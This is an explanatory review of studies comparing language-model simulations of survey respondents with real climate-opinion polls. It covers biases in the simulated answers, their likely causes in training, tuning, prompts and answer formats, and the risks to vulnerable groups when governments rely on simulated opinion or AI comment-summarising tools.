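*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) examined the same tendency on a climate question, using a 2025 survey of 377 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw three memes containing false claims about climate change and rated how accurate each claim was and how willing they were to share it. The researchers turned the memes into text descriptions and had a range of models answer the same questions in each participant's place. They also had the models answer for participants in a health survey and a South Korean survey on pandemic politics.

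The unusually detailed profiles covered each person's demographic traits, political leaning, trust in science, social media use and the people they discussed things with. The table shows how much of the variation in climate answers these details together explained among people not used to fit the statistical model. The range for simulated answers covers three ways of writing the prompt.

| Climate claims | Real people | Simulated people |
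|---|---|---|
| Variation in belief explained by the profile | 10% | 72–76% |
| Variation in willingness to share explained | 21% | 73–75% |
| Correlation between belief and sharing | 0.42 | 0.95–0.96 |

Real people often share claims they don't quite believe and hold beliefs they would never share. Simulated people were willing to share a claim almost exactly to the degree that they thought it was accurate.

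Attitudes and social networks both helped to predict real people's answers, but nearly all the predictive power for the simulated answers came from attitudes and habits. Removing the network details from the statistical model made its predictions of the simulated answers little or no worse. The traits that the language models overweighted most included trust in science, political leaning and social media use.

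The comparison of 10% with 76% overstates the problem because Choi and colleagues first averaged the answers of all their models for each person. Averaging cancels the quirks of individual models and keeps what they share, which is mostly their reaction to the profile, whereas each real person's answer keeps its quirks. Suppose the profile explains 40% of the variation in any one model's answers and the rest is unrelated from model to model. Averaging ten such models cuts the unrelated part from 0.6 to 0.06, so the profile's share rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06), or 87%. Averaging also raises the correlation between belief and sharing. It affects the contrast between attitudes and networks less, so that contrast is the more reliable result.

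The sample was also small and came from a paid online panel, and the models read descriptions of the images, while people saw the images themselves. The study measures belief in false claims, not worry. Even so, it suggests that belief follows trust in science too closely in a simulated climate public, with nearly everyone who trusts science rejecting the claims and nearly everyone else accepting them.

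### Do groups come out too different or too alike?

Pew, Chen and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues all found that models exaggerate how much people's views depend on who they are. Wang and colleagues used a design much like Pew's but found that models make groups look more alike than they are. They gave eleven models each person's demographic record and eight of that person's earlier answers, then asked about economic inequality, national identity and immigration. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality.

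The findings may conflict partly because the studies record a model's answers differently. Wang and colleagues scored the probabilities that a model gave to all the options, whereas filling in a questionnaire means choosing one. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a country with a 30-point gap between majority and minority, a model gives concern a probability of 60% for the majority and 48% for the minority. The gap between its probabilities is only 12 points, but if it picks the likelier answer each time, the gap becomes 100 points. The same model would count as flattening in one study and as stereotyping in the other.

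That can't be the full answer, because Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration when their models gave percentages. The choice of comparisons also contributes. Wang and colleagues counted only pairs of groups whose measured difference was at least 5 points and statistically significant. This rule favours pairs whose measured difference is larger than the real one by chance, so it makes a model appear to flatten differences somewhat more than it does.

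The subject of the question seems to matter too. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, including health, crime, politics and values. The models understated differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group on the same question in opposite ways. The models also erased group differences in lived experience, such as access to services, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models preserve differences in circumstances.

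Ratto found that the models' answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. Flattening alone can't explain this. In the example, giving both groups the average of 69% is wrong by 6 points for the majority and 24 for the minority, while moving each group halfway to the average is wrong by only 3 and 12. To do worse than the average, a model must get the overall level wrong, put groups in the wrong order or at least double the real differences between them.

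When language models simulate opinion on climate, they shrink some differences between groups and exaggerate others. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that the models understated the gender gap and overstated the ideological gap. This resembles the misinformation study, in which the models overused political leaning and neglected less familiar influences, though the widened gap between Black and White respondents doesn't fit that pattern.

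A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that models misrepresent people who don't fit their group. The researchers gave models one person's earlier answers together with another person's demographic profile. More group differences appeared when they sorted the results by that profile than by the demographics of the person who gave the earlier answers. If models treat climate the same way, a simulation of a conservative who worries about global warming will tend to answer like a typical conservative.

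### "Don't know" and the answer that sounds better

Some simulated agreement comes from removing people who have no opinion. In the test by Verasight and Morris, about 3% of people answered "don't know", but the best model almost never did, according to FlowingData. Researchers sometimes cause this with their instructions. Choi and colleagues told their models never to reply "unknown" and to make a best estimate if the profile lacked the information.

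In the April 2026 survey by Yale and George Mason universities, 68% of people said global warming was happening and 16% didn't know. Leaving out those who didn't know raises the share who said yes to 81%. A simulation that offers only yes and no could match that 81% exactly and still look 13 points too high when compared with the 68%.

The choice of options matters even more on the cause of warming. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* reports that in a Pew survey from March 2026, 48% of Americans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity and 22% mostly because of natural patterns. The other 30% chose neither. If a simulation offered only those two causes, the comparable human figure would be 69%, the share choosing human activity among people who chose either cause.

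Even real survey data need careful reading, because they don't always count unsure people separately. According to the notes to that survey, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W189* (2026), unsure respondents have their own category only on questions that offer "Not sure" as an option. On other questions, the "no answer" category includes telephone respondents who say they don't know, along with refusals and questions skipped online.

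People also tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. If concern about the climate sounds more responsible than indifference, surveys may overstate it. If a survey overstates concern by 5 points and a model's figure is 10 points above the survey's, the model is 15 points too high. The bias is probably stronger when an interviewer asks the questions, as in telephone polls such as the UN's, than when people fill in a survey alone. Models learn from public writing, which is subject to the same pressure, and tuning may also have made them more likely to give agreeable answers. None of the climate studies separates these influences.

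### How well established is overstated climate concern?

The table lists the results that show in which direction simulated opinion differs from real opinion. They all concern the American public, except for the investor survey and the estimates for 125 countries.

| Models | What they simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Whether global warming is happening, from demographic profiles | Far too high: nearly everyone said yes |
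| GPT-4 | The same, with three climate attitudes added | Answered "no" too often |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o and four small models | 20 climate questions, from profiles with politics but no climate attitudes | Too high on 16 questions, but too low for very conservative people |
| Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Retail investors' concern about climate change | Too high: all described themselves as highly concerned |
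| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The environment or economic growth | Chose the environment 6.1 points too seldom |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Share of people willing to pay 1% of income, in 125 countries | Off by 34.7 points on average, with some large underestimates |

The evidence of overstatement is strongest for belief that global warming is happening. Two research groups found that models from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3 overstated this belief when simulating Americans from demographic profiles. For concern and policy support more broadly, the main evidence is the study by Kim and colleagues. The models' average error in that study was small, about a sixth of a step on the four-point worry scale, and smaller than many of their errors for particular groups. In the UN comparison, most models also expressed more concern than people in most of the 72 countries, but the models weren't asked to represent anyone.

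The two results that go the other way both involve sacrifices, either accepting some lost jobs to put the environment ahead of growth or giving up 1% of one's income. Models may exaggerate people's concern when it requires no sacrifice and underestimate what they would give up. This is only a guess so far, because one result comes from an early ChatGPT model and the other from a single small model, and the 20 questions on which newer models were mostly too high included policies such as carbon taxes.

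Tests that use familiar questions may also make models look more accurate than they would be on new ones. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, argues in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that models do better on opinions of President Trump, on which pollsters have published thousands of results, than on new questions. Pollsters have asked Americans about worry over global warming for many years, but far less about a particular heat-pump subsidy or a local wind farm, which an official is more likely to ask a model about.

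## Why do the models misjudge some groups more than others?

Errors can enter a simulated opinion at four stages: training the model on text, tuning it to be helpful, putting a group label in the prompt, and turning the output into a survey answer. The evidence is strongest for the label and the answer format, because researchers have changed them and measured how the answers changed. The evidence on training text is only correlational, and the evidence on tuning comes from a few comparisons between versions of a model, some of which also differ in other ways. Most of these studies cover politics and values in general, so applying their findings to climate is an assumption.

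### Training text

The usual explanation for errors outside the West is that models learn mostly from English text. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) offers this explanation but doesn't test it. In the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched Americans' votes better than Germans'. It also matched Americans' opinions better than those of Chinese people, for whom it did little better than random guessing. But the American opinion questions were about immigration, guns, abortion, climate change and services for same-sex couples, while the Chinese ones were about political institutions, individual freedom, free markets, tradition and nationalism. The opinion comparison therefore can't separate the effect of language from the effects of country and topic.

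A shortage of German text can't easily explain why the model did better for some German parties than for others. Its answers matched those of more than 80% of voters for the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD, but far fewer for the Free Democrats, the Greens and the Left. Qi and colleagues suggest that coalition politics makes some German votes hard to predict from party and ideology. A shortage of text also can't easily explain why the model did notably worse for people aged 18 to 30, who are active online.

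*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), from the same team as the earlier 66-country comparison, tested six models on 11 countries. The models matched public opinion better in countries where they also answered questions about everyday life more accurately, with correlations from about 0.5 to 0.86. However, the prompts for the opinion questions didn't name a country, so the pattern may only mean that well-documented countries also hold opinions close to the models' defaults. The link between errors and internet use in Powdthavee and Geiger's preprint is open to similar doubts, since countries with less internet access differ in many other ways.

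Who wrote the training text may also matter, because a model learns about a group both from its members' writing and from outsiders' descriptions of them. In one survey that Wang and colleagues used, Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Six of eleven models predicted the opposite, even with each person's profile and eight earlier answers in the prompt. A regression fitted to the real answers did not make this mistake, so the respondents' own answers don't explain it. Outsiders' writing is a plausible source, but none of these studies trained one model on text by a group and another on text about it.

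### Tuning

Many developers have people rate a model's answers and then tune the model towards the answers the raters prefer. If raters prefer caring, agreeable answers, tuning could make a simulated public look too worried about the climate. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. The early American comparison found that a tuned OpenAI model resembled every group less than an untuned one, but the two models may have differed in ways besides tuning.

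Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, made a similar comparison with Mistral 7B on Pew questions. The untuned model's answers were off by an average of 0.37 steps on the answer scale, and the tuned model's by 0.66. Yet the tuned model's answers distinguished slightly better between groups. For 64% of pairs of groups, its answers for one group were closer to that group's real answers than to the other's, compared with 52% to 62% for the untuned model, depending on the traits that defined the groups. Tuning may therefore have made the answers worse overall but the differences between groups a little more realistic.

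This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings. The untuned model was version 0.1 and the tuned one version 0.2, and the tuned model received its questions in a chat format. Tuning a model to follow instructions also doesn't necessarily involve ratings.

Robbani made a better-controlled comparison with three versions of Qwen3 8B that differed only in their later training. The first was the original untuned model. Other researchers had trained the second on about ten billion words and word fragments recording human behaviour, and had then improved the third through trial and error with rewards. The accuracy of the answers differed by at most 0.03 steps. Even training meant to make a model imitate people did little to improve its accuracy about groups, but the comparison did not test the effect of the ratings that make chatbots agreeable.

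### The group label in the prompt

The clearest experimental evidence is for the effect of the group label in the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave models one person's earlier answers paired with another person's profile. The typical model reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey when its responses were sorted by the label, but only 12% when they were sorted by the actual traits of the person who gave the earlier answers.

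For example, Americans earning $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. Simulated people with those two income labels differed by 51 points. When the researchers sorted the same answers by people's real incomes, the difference was 2 points.

Following the label sometimes works, since income does predict who owns shares. Given everyone's correct profile, the typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes, compared with 77% for the regression. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted the reverse. Worry about climate change is also an attitude,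 so a label such as "religious" may be a poor guide to it.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

A model may misjudge a group because it learned too little about the group, or because it learned enough but its answers barely depend on that knowledge. Robbani tried to distinguish between these possibilities by examining the internals of Mistral 7B.

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Robbani gave the untuned model descriptions of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and recorded these numbers at 1,089 places inside it. If the model has accurate information about how groups differ, groups that answer Pew's questions similarly should have similar numbers. Similarity in answers and similarity in numbers had a correlation of up to 0.63, after a correction for the number of places searched.

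To test whether the answers depended on this information, Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt with another group's. The answers moved only about 0.004 steps closer to the new group's real ones, less than 2% of the model's average error. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 points, but swapping the identities changed the simulated answer by only 1.7 points. The 2% figure covers only movement toward the new group's real answers, but in a second calculation, on different questions, the answers also moved very little. The table gives those results as a percentage of each model's error.

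| Traits in the description | Correlation inside the untuned model | Movement, untuned | Movement, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

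The information inside the model was weakest and least stable for groups defined partly by race. For race and religion, the correlation at the best place in the model was 0.16 with one phrasing of the description and 0.45 with another. Race did not necessarily have the least effect on the answers, though. Changing race and ideology together shifted the answers the most, but ideology probably caused much of that shift, since changing race and religion together had very little effect.

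Robbani also copied the model's internal numbers for one group into the model while it was answering for another. The answers clearly moved towards the copied group's real opinions only for race and ideology, where the internal information was among the least accurate. For age and party, where it was among the most accurate, the effect was too uncertain to establish a shift. A model can therefore contain accurate information about how groups differ without its answers depending on it.

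That information is less useful than the correlations suggest, because the correlations average over hundreds of questions. A statistical model using the internal numbers from one place in Mistral came 21% to 31% closer to real opinion than Mistral's answers did. But Robbani had fitted it to other groups' real answers to the same questions, and giving every group the average of those answers came even closer. On single questions, neither the internal numbers nor Mistral's answers ranked the groups well. Their correlations with the real order were 0.11 at most, when more than 0.8 was possible. Even if Mistral's answers reflected all the information in its internal numbers, they would therefore still have large errors.

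Identity has little effect here, whereas other studies find that models exaggerate political differences. This may be because Mistral 7B is a small, old model and Robbani looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters, which can differ from what a model would write in full. The findings can also both be true, because if the simulated members of each group hardly differ from one another, even a small shift between groups makes up much of the remaining variation.

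### Uncommon groups and the order of the facts

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested a wide range of models on 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of 17,673 Americans. Their draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, concludes that the models rely heavily on stereotypes about parties. Every model had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats.

The detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show how an overall figure can hide larger errors within each party. The average error in support for a policy was 10.3 points for the whole public, but 17.6 for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. Weighted by group size, the party errors average about 21 points, so roughly half of the error cancels out in the overall figure. Errors can cancel only if they go in opposite directions, as they would if the model made Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative.

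Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply for less common groups such as Black Republicans, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo results only partly support this. The last column of the table appears to show the share of the 30 questions on which the simulated and real majorities took the same side.

| Group | People surveyed | Average error (points) | Majority on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
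| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, but the model identified Black Republicans' majority view on only half the questions, no better than chance. Perhaps Black Republicans are more evenly divided on many policies, so an error of the same size more often leads the model to predict the wrong majority. With 121 Black Republicans in the sample, their real majority view is also uncertain on close questions.

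Shor and colleagues then tested whether the order of the facts in a profile matters. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo simulate the same 200 people 100 times, shuffling their demographic and ideological details each time. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest overall results across the runs were at least 10 points apart. The largest gap, on an abortion question, was almost 20 points. On the four environmental questions and one about a carbon tariff, the gaps were 7 to 10 points.

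These gaps are between the most extreme of 100 runs. On the environmental questions, a run typically differed from the average by 1.5 to 2 points, and some of that may be ordinary randomness. People's opinions don't depend on whether age is listed before party, but a researcher who uses a single order could be several points off without knowing it.

### The answer format

Liu and colleagues use "knowledge" for the percentages a model states for a group and "behaviour" for the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. When three models answered World Values Survey questions for named countries, the two measures gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

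The spread of answers differed even more. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split across all the options, real answers averaged 0.77. The models' stated percentages were too evenly spread, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the probabilities implied by their answers were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The stated percentages were closer to real opinion overall, mainly because their spread was closer to that of real answers, but they were hardly better at identifying a country's most common answer.

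The format can therefore change which groups a model appears to represent well. Evenly spread percentages are close to the opinions of an evenly divided public, even if the model learned nothing about that public. The stated percentages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an American model, matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries, although the prompt didn't name the country and the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly. Concentrated probabilities instead favour groups whose members mostly agree.

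Calling the stated percentages "knowledge" overstates what they show, because the model generates them too, and an even spread may just be a cautious guess. Liu and colleagues suggest blending the two distributions, which raised agreement with the models' own most likely answers from 71.6% to 95.6% across six models and three sets of questions. But the blend described the public slightly worse, as the share of answers that would have to change to match real people rose from 28.8% to 33.8%.

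Drawing one answer per simulated person, as Pew did, can also turn a common attitude into near-unanimity, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### Larger and newer models

A model can get better at predicting individuals while getting worse at simulating their group. Suppose 60% of a group are worried about climate change. A model that answers "worried" for everyone is right about 60% of them. A model that answers "worried" for a random 60% matches the group's overall split exactly, but it is right about only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the individuals. Training that rewards the most likely answer therefore favours the less realistic simulation. More training text may not help either, if most of what it adds about a group was written by outsiders.

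Larger models do somewhat better. Wang and colleagues found that in each of five model families, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey. But even the best models, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of these differences, compared with 82% for the regression. Four of the five larger models also got the direction of more differences wrong when given people's profiles than without them.

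Newer models have not reliably done better. In the results from Shor and colleagues, the typical topline error was 6.7 points for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor Gemini 3 Flash, but the typical error within parties rose from 16.3 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 mini's error within parties was 16.0 points, about the same as the 15.7 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 mini was more accurate than the older model for Republicans but less accurate for independents. These are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest ones may do better.

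Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that accuracy did not reliably improve when the firm switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added voter turnout and an attitude question to the profiles. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Because the firm changed several things at once, the test can't isolate the effect of the newer model. Verasight also reports that more data and bigger models didn't help in its later digital-twin experiments.

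### Separating training text from tuning

None of these studies varied both the training text and the tuning. An experiment could do so by starting with two copies of the same untuned model. Researchers would train one further on text written by one group, such as Kenyans, and the other on the same amount of ordinary text. They would then tune a copy of each with the same human ratings and leave another copy untuned. All four models would answer the same climate questions as Kenyans would, in the same format, and the researchers would compare the answers with those from a survey in Kenya.

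| Signed error | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | A | B |
| Text by the group | C | D |

The effect of the text is C − A, and the effect of tuning is B − A. The difference (D − C) − (B − A) shows whether tuning has a different effect on a model trained on more text by the group. If the errors were A = −12, B = −13, C = −4 and D = −12 points, the added text would remove 8 points of error and tuning would put them back. Testing only tuned models would then show an improvement of 1 point and wrongly suggest that the text hardly mattered.

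A third copy, trained on outsiders' writing about Kenyans, would test the stereotype explanation. Repeating the tuning with raters from different countries would test whether the raters' own views matter. The researchers would need to train each version several times, since chance differences between runs could be as large as the effects. They would also have to measure answers by the probability the model gives each answer letter, because untuned models often don't write percentages when asked.

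## What can go wrong for vulnerable groups when policy relies on simulated opinion?

An error in simulated opinion harms a group only when someone acts on it. Researchers have measured many such errors, but the harms that critics expect for minorities and people exposed to climate change are still predictions. Kim and colleagues cite two US government tools as examples, but neither appears to simulate anyone. They describe one as helping with planning and the other as handling comments from real people.

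### What governments use now

US agencies that want to change an environmental rule usually have to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments on it. Each year there are thousands of rules and millions of comments, according to *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026), a talk that draws on 26 interviews at state and federal agencies. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand (Government Executive, 2026). Software now does much of this sorting.

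Mistakes in sorting comments are easier to find than mistakes in simulating opinion. Anyone with access to the comments can check a summary against them, but the only real way to check simulated respondents is to survey the people they stand for. Comments come only from people who chose to write, so even a perfect summary can't show what share of the public supports a rule.

Kim and colleagues cite the Energy Department's CALLM, which they describe as a tool for resilience planning, and the Interior Department's PCAT, which they say processes public comments. Their source is the federal government's 2024 inventory of AI uses. Other government documents add little about either tool. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* (2025) doesn't mention PCAT. Its examples include finding walrus herds in satellite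 images, predicting where invasive mussels could live and helping visitors plan trips to national parks. None of the examples simulates opinion, but they cover only a few of the 180 uses of AI that the department lists. A compliance plan from the Department of the Interior (2024) mentions joint work with other agencies on tools for processing comments, which fits the description of PCAT, but the plan doesn't name it. The introduction to the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* doesn't describe CALLM.

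PCAT was also short for an older product, the Public Comment Analysis Toolkit. According to Texifter's *PCAT*, the company began replacing it with DiscoverText in 2012. The Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the Interior Department, has used DiscoverText to remove duplicates from mass mailings, according to KMWorld's *Text analytics reaches new territory*. Neither source links the old toolkit to the department's current PCAT.

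Several other agencies use or are testing AI to process comments. One regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is piloting a tool that summarises comments and drafts replies, according to the National Law Review. The EPA doesn't class this as a high-impact use because it says the output isn't the "principal basis" for decisions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

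The tool closest to simulating public opinion is part of PermitAI, a set of tools for environmental reviews that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is building. Inside EPA (2025) reports that it would show agencies the concerns of likely stakeholders, beyond those raised in formal comments. It would be simulating opinion if a language model writes these concerns on behalf of people who have said nothing, but not if the software only finds them in old documents.

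None of these documents describes simulated respondents informing an environmental policy. The documented uses of simulated climate respondents are in research. Policy uses may have gone unrecorded, since an official or a consultant can ask a chatbot what the public thinks without listing it in any inventory.

### How comment tools can lose small groups

Kim and colleagues expect AI summaries of comments to hide differences by race, gender and ideology, as simulated answers do. Their experiment didn't test this, because the models answered questions based on a person's profile. A summary starts from what a person wrote, which often contains no information about the writer's race or income. Tools that summarize comments could still fail small groups, but for a different reason.

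PNNL published a partial test of its comment tool on 250 letters, 150 about a federal plan for solar power in western states and 100 about a proposal under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. The tool had to pick out the passages that an agency should consider, without feedback from experts. In the solar letters, experts had also picked 78% of the text the tool chose, but the tool found only 20% of the text the experts picked. The results for the bird letters were almost the same.

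The experts tended to select more text than the tool did, so it may have caught part of a point that counts as missed. But suppose it really has a 20% chance of catching each mention of a concern. If n letters mention the concern, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 20% for one letter, 49% for three and 89% for ten. A national campaign with thousands of letters would be almost certain to make it into the summary. A fishing village that sent one letter probably wouldn't. The formula treats each letter as a separate draw, which is too simple, because a tool may catch or miss all the letters that use similar words.

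Staff can trace each concern in the tool's output back to the comments and correct it, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025). This helps them find mistakes in what the tool selected, but does little to help them find what it left out unless someone also reads the original comments.

### Outreach aimed at the wrong people

Simulated opinion could mislead an agency deciding whom to contact about climate change. The effect depends on the agency's goal.

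| Error in the simulation | Campaign to persuade people who aren't worried | Campaign to involve people who already are |
|---|---|---|
| Group looks less worried than it is | Spends money on people who already agree | Skips people who would have joined |
| Group looks more worried than it is | Skips people it meant to reach | Invites people with little interest |

Kim and colleagues predict that outreach planners would overestimate the engagement needs of groups whose concern the models overstate. Planners of a persuasion campaign would be more likely to underestimate those needs, because a group that already looks worried would seem to need less attention. The paper's main example of a group that outreach would miss is Black conservative men. But its figures for very conservative Black respondents come from about ten people, which is too few to justify redirecting a campaign.

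A small error in simulated opinion can do more harm than a large one if the true figure is close to a policy cut-off. Suppose a state funds climate education in every county where fewer than 60% of people are worried. A county where 58% are worried would lose its funding if a simulation estimated 62%, an error of only 4 points. A county where 30% are worried would keep its funding even if the simulation estimated 50%, an error of 20 points. A model's average error across counties therefore doesn't show whether its errors would change which counties get funding.

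Agencies might also use simulated people to choose a message. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested three language models on 11 interventions from climate psychology and found that simulated answers can look plausible even when they misrepresent the interventions' effects.

| Share supporting a policy | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
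| No message | 62% | 62% |
| Message A | 62% | 65% |
| Message B | 66% | 63% |

Every simulated figure is within 3 points of the real one. But message A, which seems to work best in the simulation, does nothing in reality, and message B, which seems weak, works. An agency that had checked only how well the simulation matched existing polls would send out message A with some confidence. If the people it most needed to reach were in danger from heat or floods, the campaign would waste money and fail to help protect them.

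### A carbon tax for the wrong public

The seven-country survey shows what a policy designer could miss by assuming that preferences in richer countries apply elsewhere. Nobody compared its results with a language model's, so the findings below illustrate the risk but don't measure a model's error.

A carbon tax makes fossil fuels more expensive and raises revenue for the government. In *The public's views on climate policies in seven large global south countries*, respondents broadly agreed with spending the money on health and education, renewable energy subsidies and research on clean technology. They gave little support to reducing the deficit or paying every household the same rebate.

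Suppose a designer in one of these countries asks a language model how to make the tax popular, and the model recommends equal rebates because its training text contains many proposals for them in richer countries. Equal rebates look fair in principle. If the tax costs a poor household $20 a year and a rich one $100, and there are equal numbers of each, the government can pay every household $60, which leaves the poor household $40 better off. If a simulated public approved of this, the result would give the designer no reason to investigate further.

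The designer would then miss opposition that a real survey would have found, and perhaps an unmet need. Some opponents may doubt that the payments would reach them, while others may value a nearby clinic more than $40. The survey's broad results don't show which reason matters more, but they would at least prompt someone to ask.

People can prefer an option that leaves them with less cash, so the survey doesn't prove that rebates are the wrong policy. A government could reasonably choose the rebate and explain why, but it can't answer an objection it doesn't know about.

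The designer would also have to ask about trade-offs. AlphaGalileo's *Survey across the Global South sheds new light on support* reports that respondents gave climate action lower priority when it competed for public money with health, education or poverty reduction.

The same survey found that knowledge about climate change predicted support for ambitious policies better than education did. A typical demographic profile includes education but not climate knowledge, and simulating more people wouldn't supply the missing information.

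### Consultation without the people consulted

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that language models that stand in for human participants misportray and flatten identity groups. A model misportrays a group if it gives answers that outsiders might expect but members wouldn't give. It flattens the group if its answers leave out the members' disagreements. A simulated consultation with Indigenous residents could make both errors at once, wrongly showing opposition to a wind farm and giving every resident the same reason for opposing it.

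Earlier findings fit both parts of this argument. In general opinion research, models reversed a real difference between Americans of Mexican and English origin. When models simulated responses to one American climate survey, most of the missing variation was among people with the same demographic traits. These errors make the argument plausible for climate consultation, but they don't show that any community has lost out as a result.

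The environmental justice argument against replacing residents with simulations would hold even if the simulations were accurate. Kim and colleagues draw on scholarship that treats who takes part in climate decisions, and how, as a condition of legitimate and effective policy. Even if a model reproduced a community's survey answers exactly, the agency wouldn't learn that the evacuation road floods before the houses do unless it had thought to ask. Residents couldn't bargain over the route of a sea wall or change their minds after hearing from their neighbours, and simulated residents couldn't complain later if the agency ignored them.

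The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* makes a similar point about tools that only sort comments. It describes comments as one of the few ways Tribes and local residents can give direct input on federal decisions about land, water and wildlife. It also warns that old environmental reviews may handle subsistence and Tribal consultation poorly, so tools that rely on them could repeat those faults faster.

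The participation argument is much stronger against replacing a public hearing or a Tribal consultation than against replacing a poll, because ordinary polls don't give people much power either. Respondents answer a fixed set of questions and have no right to a reply and no part in the negotiation. But they can still give answers that nobody expected, and those answers are evidence that officials have to explain away if they want to ignore them.

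A simulation could do particular damage by making a consultation look more inclusive than it was. An agency could report the views of 5,000 residents from 40 demographic groups without having spoken to any of them. Someone from a group that the simulation got wrong would face an official record saying that people like them had agreed. Kim and colleagues fear that comment tools could have a similar effect, leaving agencies confident that they have "analyzed all public comments" when the summary distorts what people wrote.

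Agencies may be more tempted to rely on simulated opinion as they hear less from the public. The Interior Department's new rules for environmental reviews significantly curtail opportunities for public and Tribal engagement, according to the conservation advocate Campbell (2026) in *New NEPA Regulations and Guidance*. Campbell does not report any plan by the department to use simulated people instead.

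Courts may limit some of these uses. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that legal experts think the EPA's actions could be open to legal challenge, depending on how the agency uses AI on comments and what it discloses. In the same article, Coglianese argues that the need for transparency and public input grows as AI comes closer to deciding, or even informing, major policy. Court challenges protect people only if they find out that an agency used AI and can afford to sue.

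### Research that builds on simulated answers

Simulated samples can also mislead policy indirectly, through research. Kim and colleagues warn that researchers could build theories on patterns that come from a model's training text. For example, a researcher who had only their simulated answers could have published a general rule that women are more concerned than men, although the survey did not find this difference among Black Americans. An agency might then plan outreach around that rule, and later models might learn it from the published paper.

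The 125-country study showed part of this chain, as a model became much less accurate when it was given its own estimates as though they were survey results. The feedback loop from published papers to later models is still a prediction.

Some campaigns would pass a model's error on to the public. Telling people how many others support climate action can encourage discussion and action, as Powdthavee and Geiger point out, but such a campaign needs an accurate figure. If a campaign in a country without a survey took its figure from a model, it could replace one false belief with another, and people who later learned the source would have good reason to distrust the next figure.

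Artificial answers can also get into surveys that claim to interview real people. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, explains the incentive in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, so someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month. Even without AI, people who rush through such surveys for the reward tend to answer "yes" or "approve". If many of them took a poll on a climate policy, they would probably make the policy look more popular than it is.

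### The case for a rough estimate

Where nobody surveys people, refusing to simulate them still leaves them without a voice. The seven-country survey cites a review of 85 studies on public views of climate taxes and laws, which included one study each on Africa and India and none on South America. An official in an unsurveyed country will still make assumptions about public opinion, perhaps from a few conversations in the capital, and a model could in principle be more accurate.

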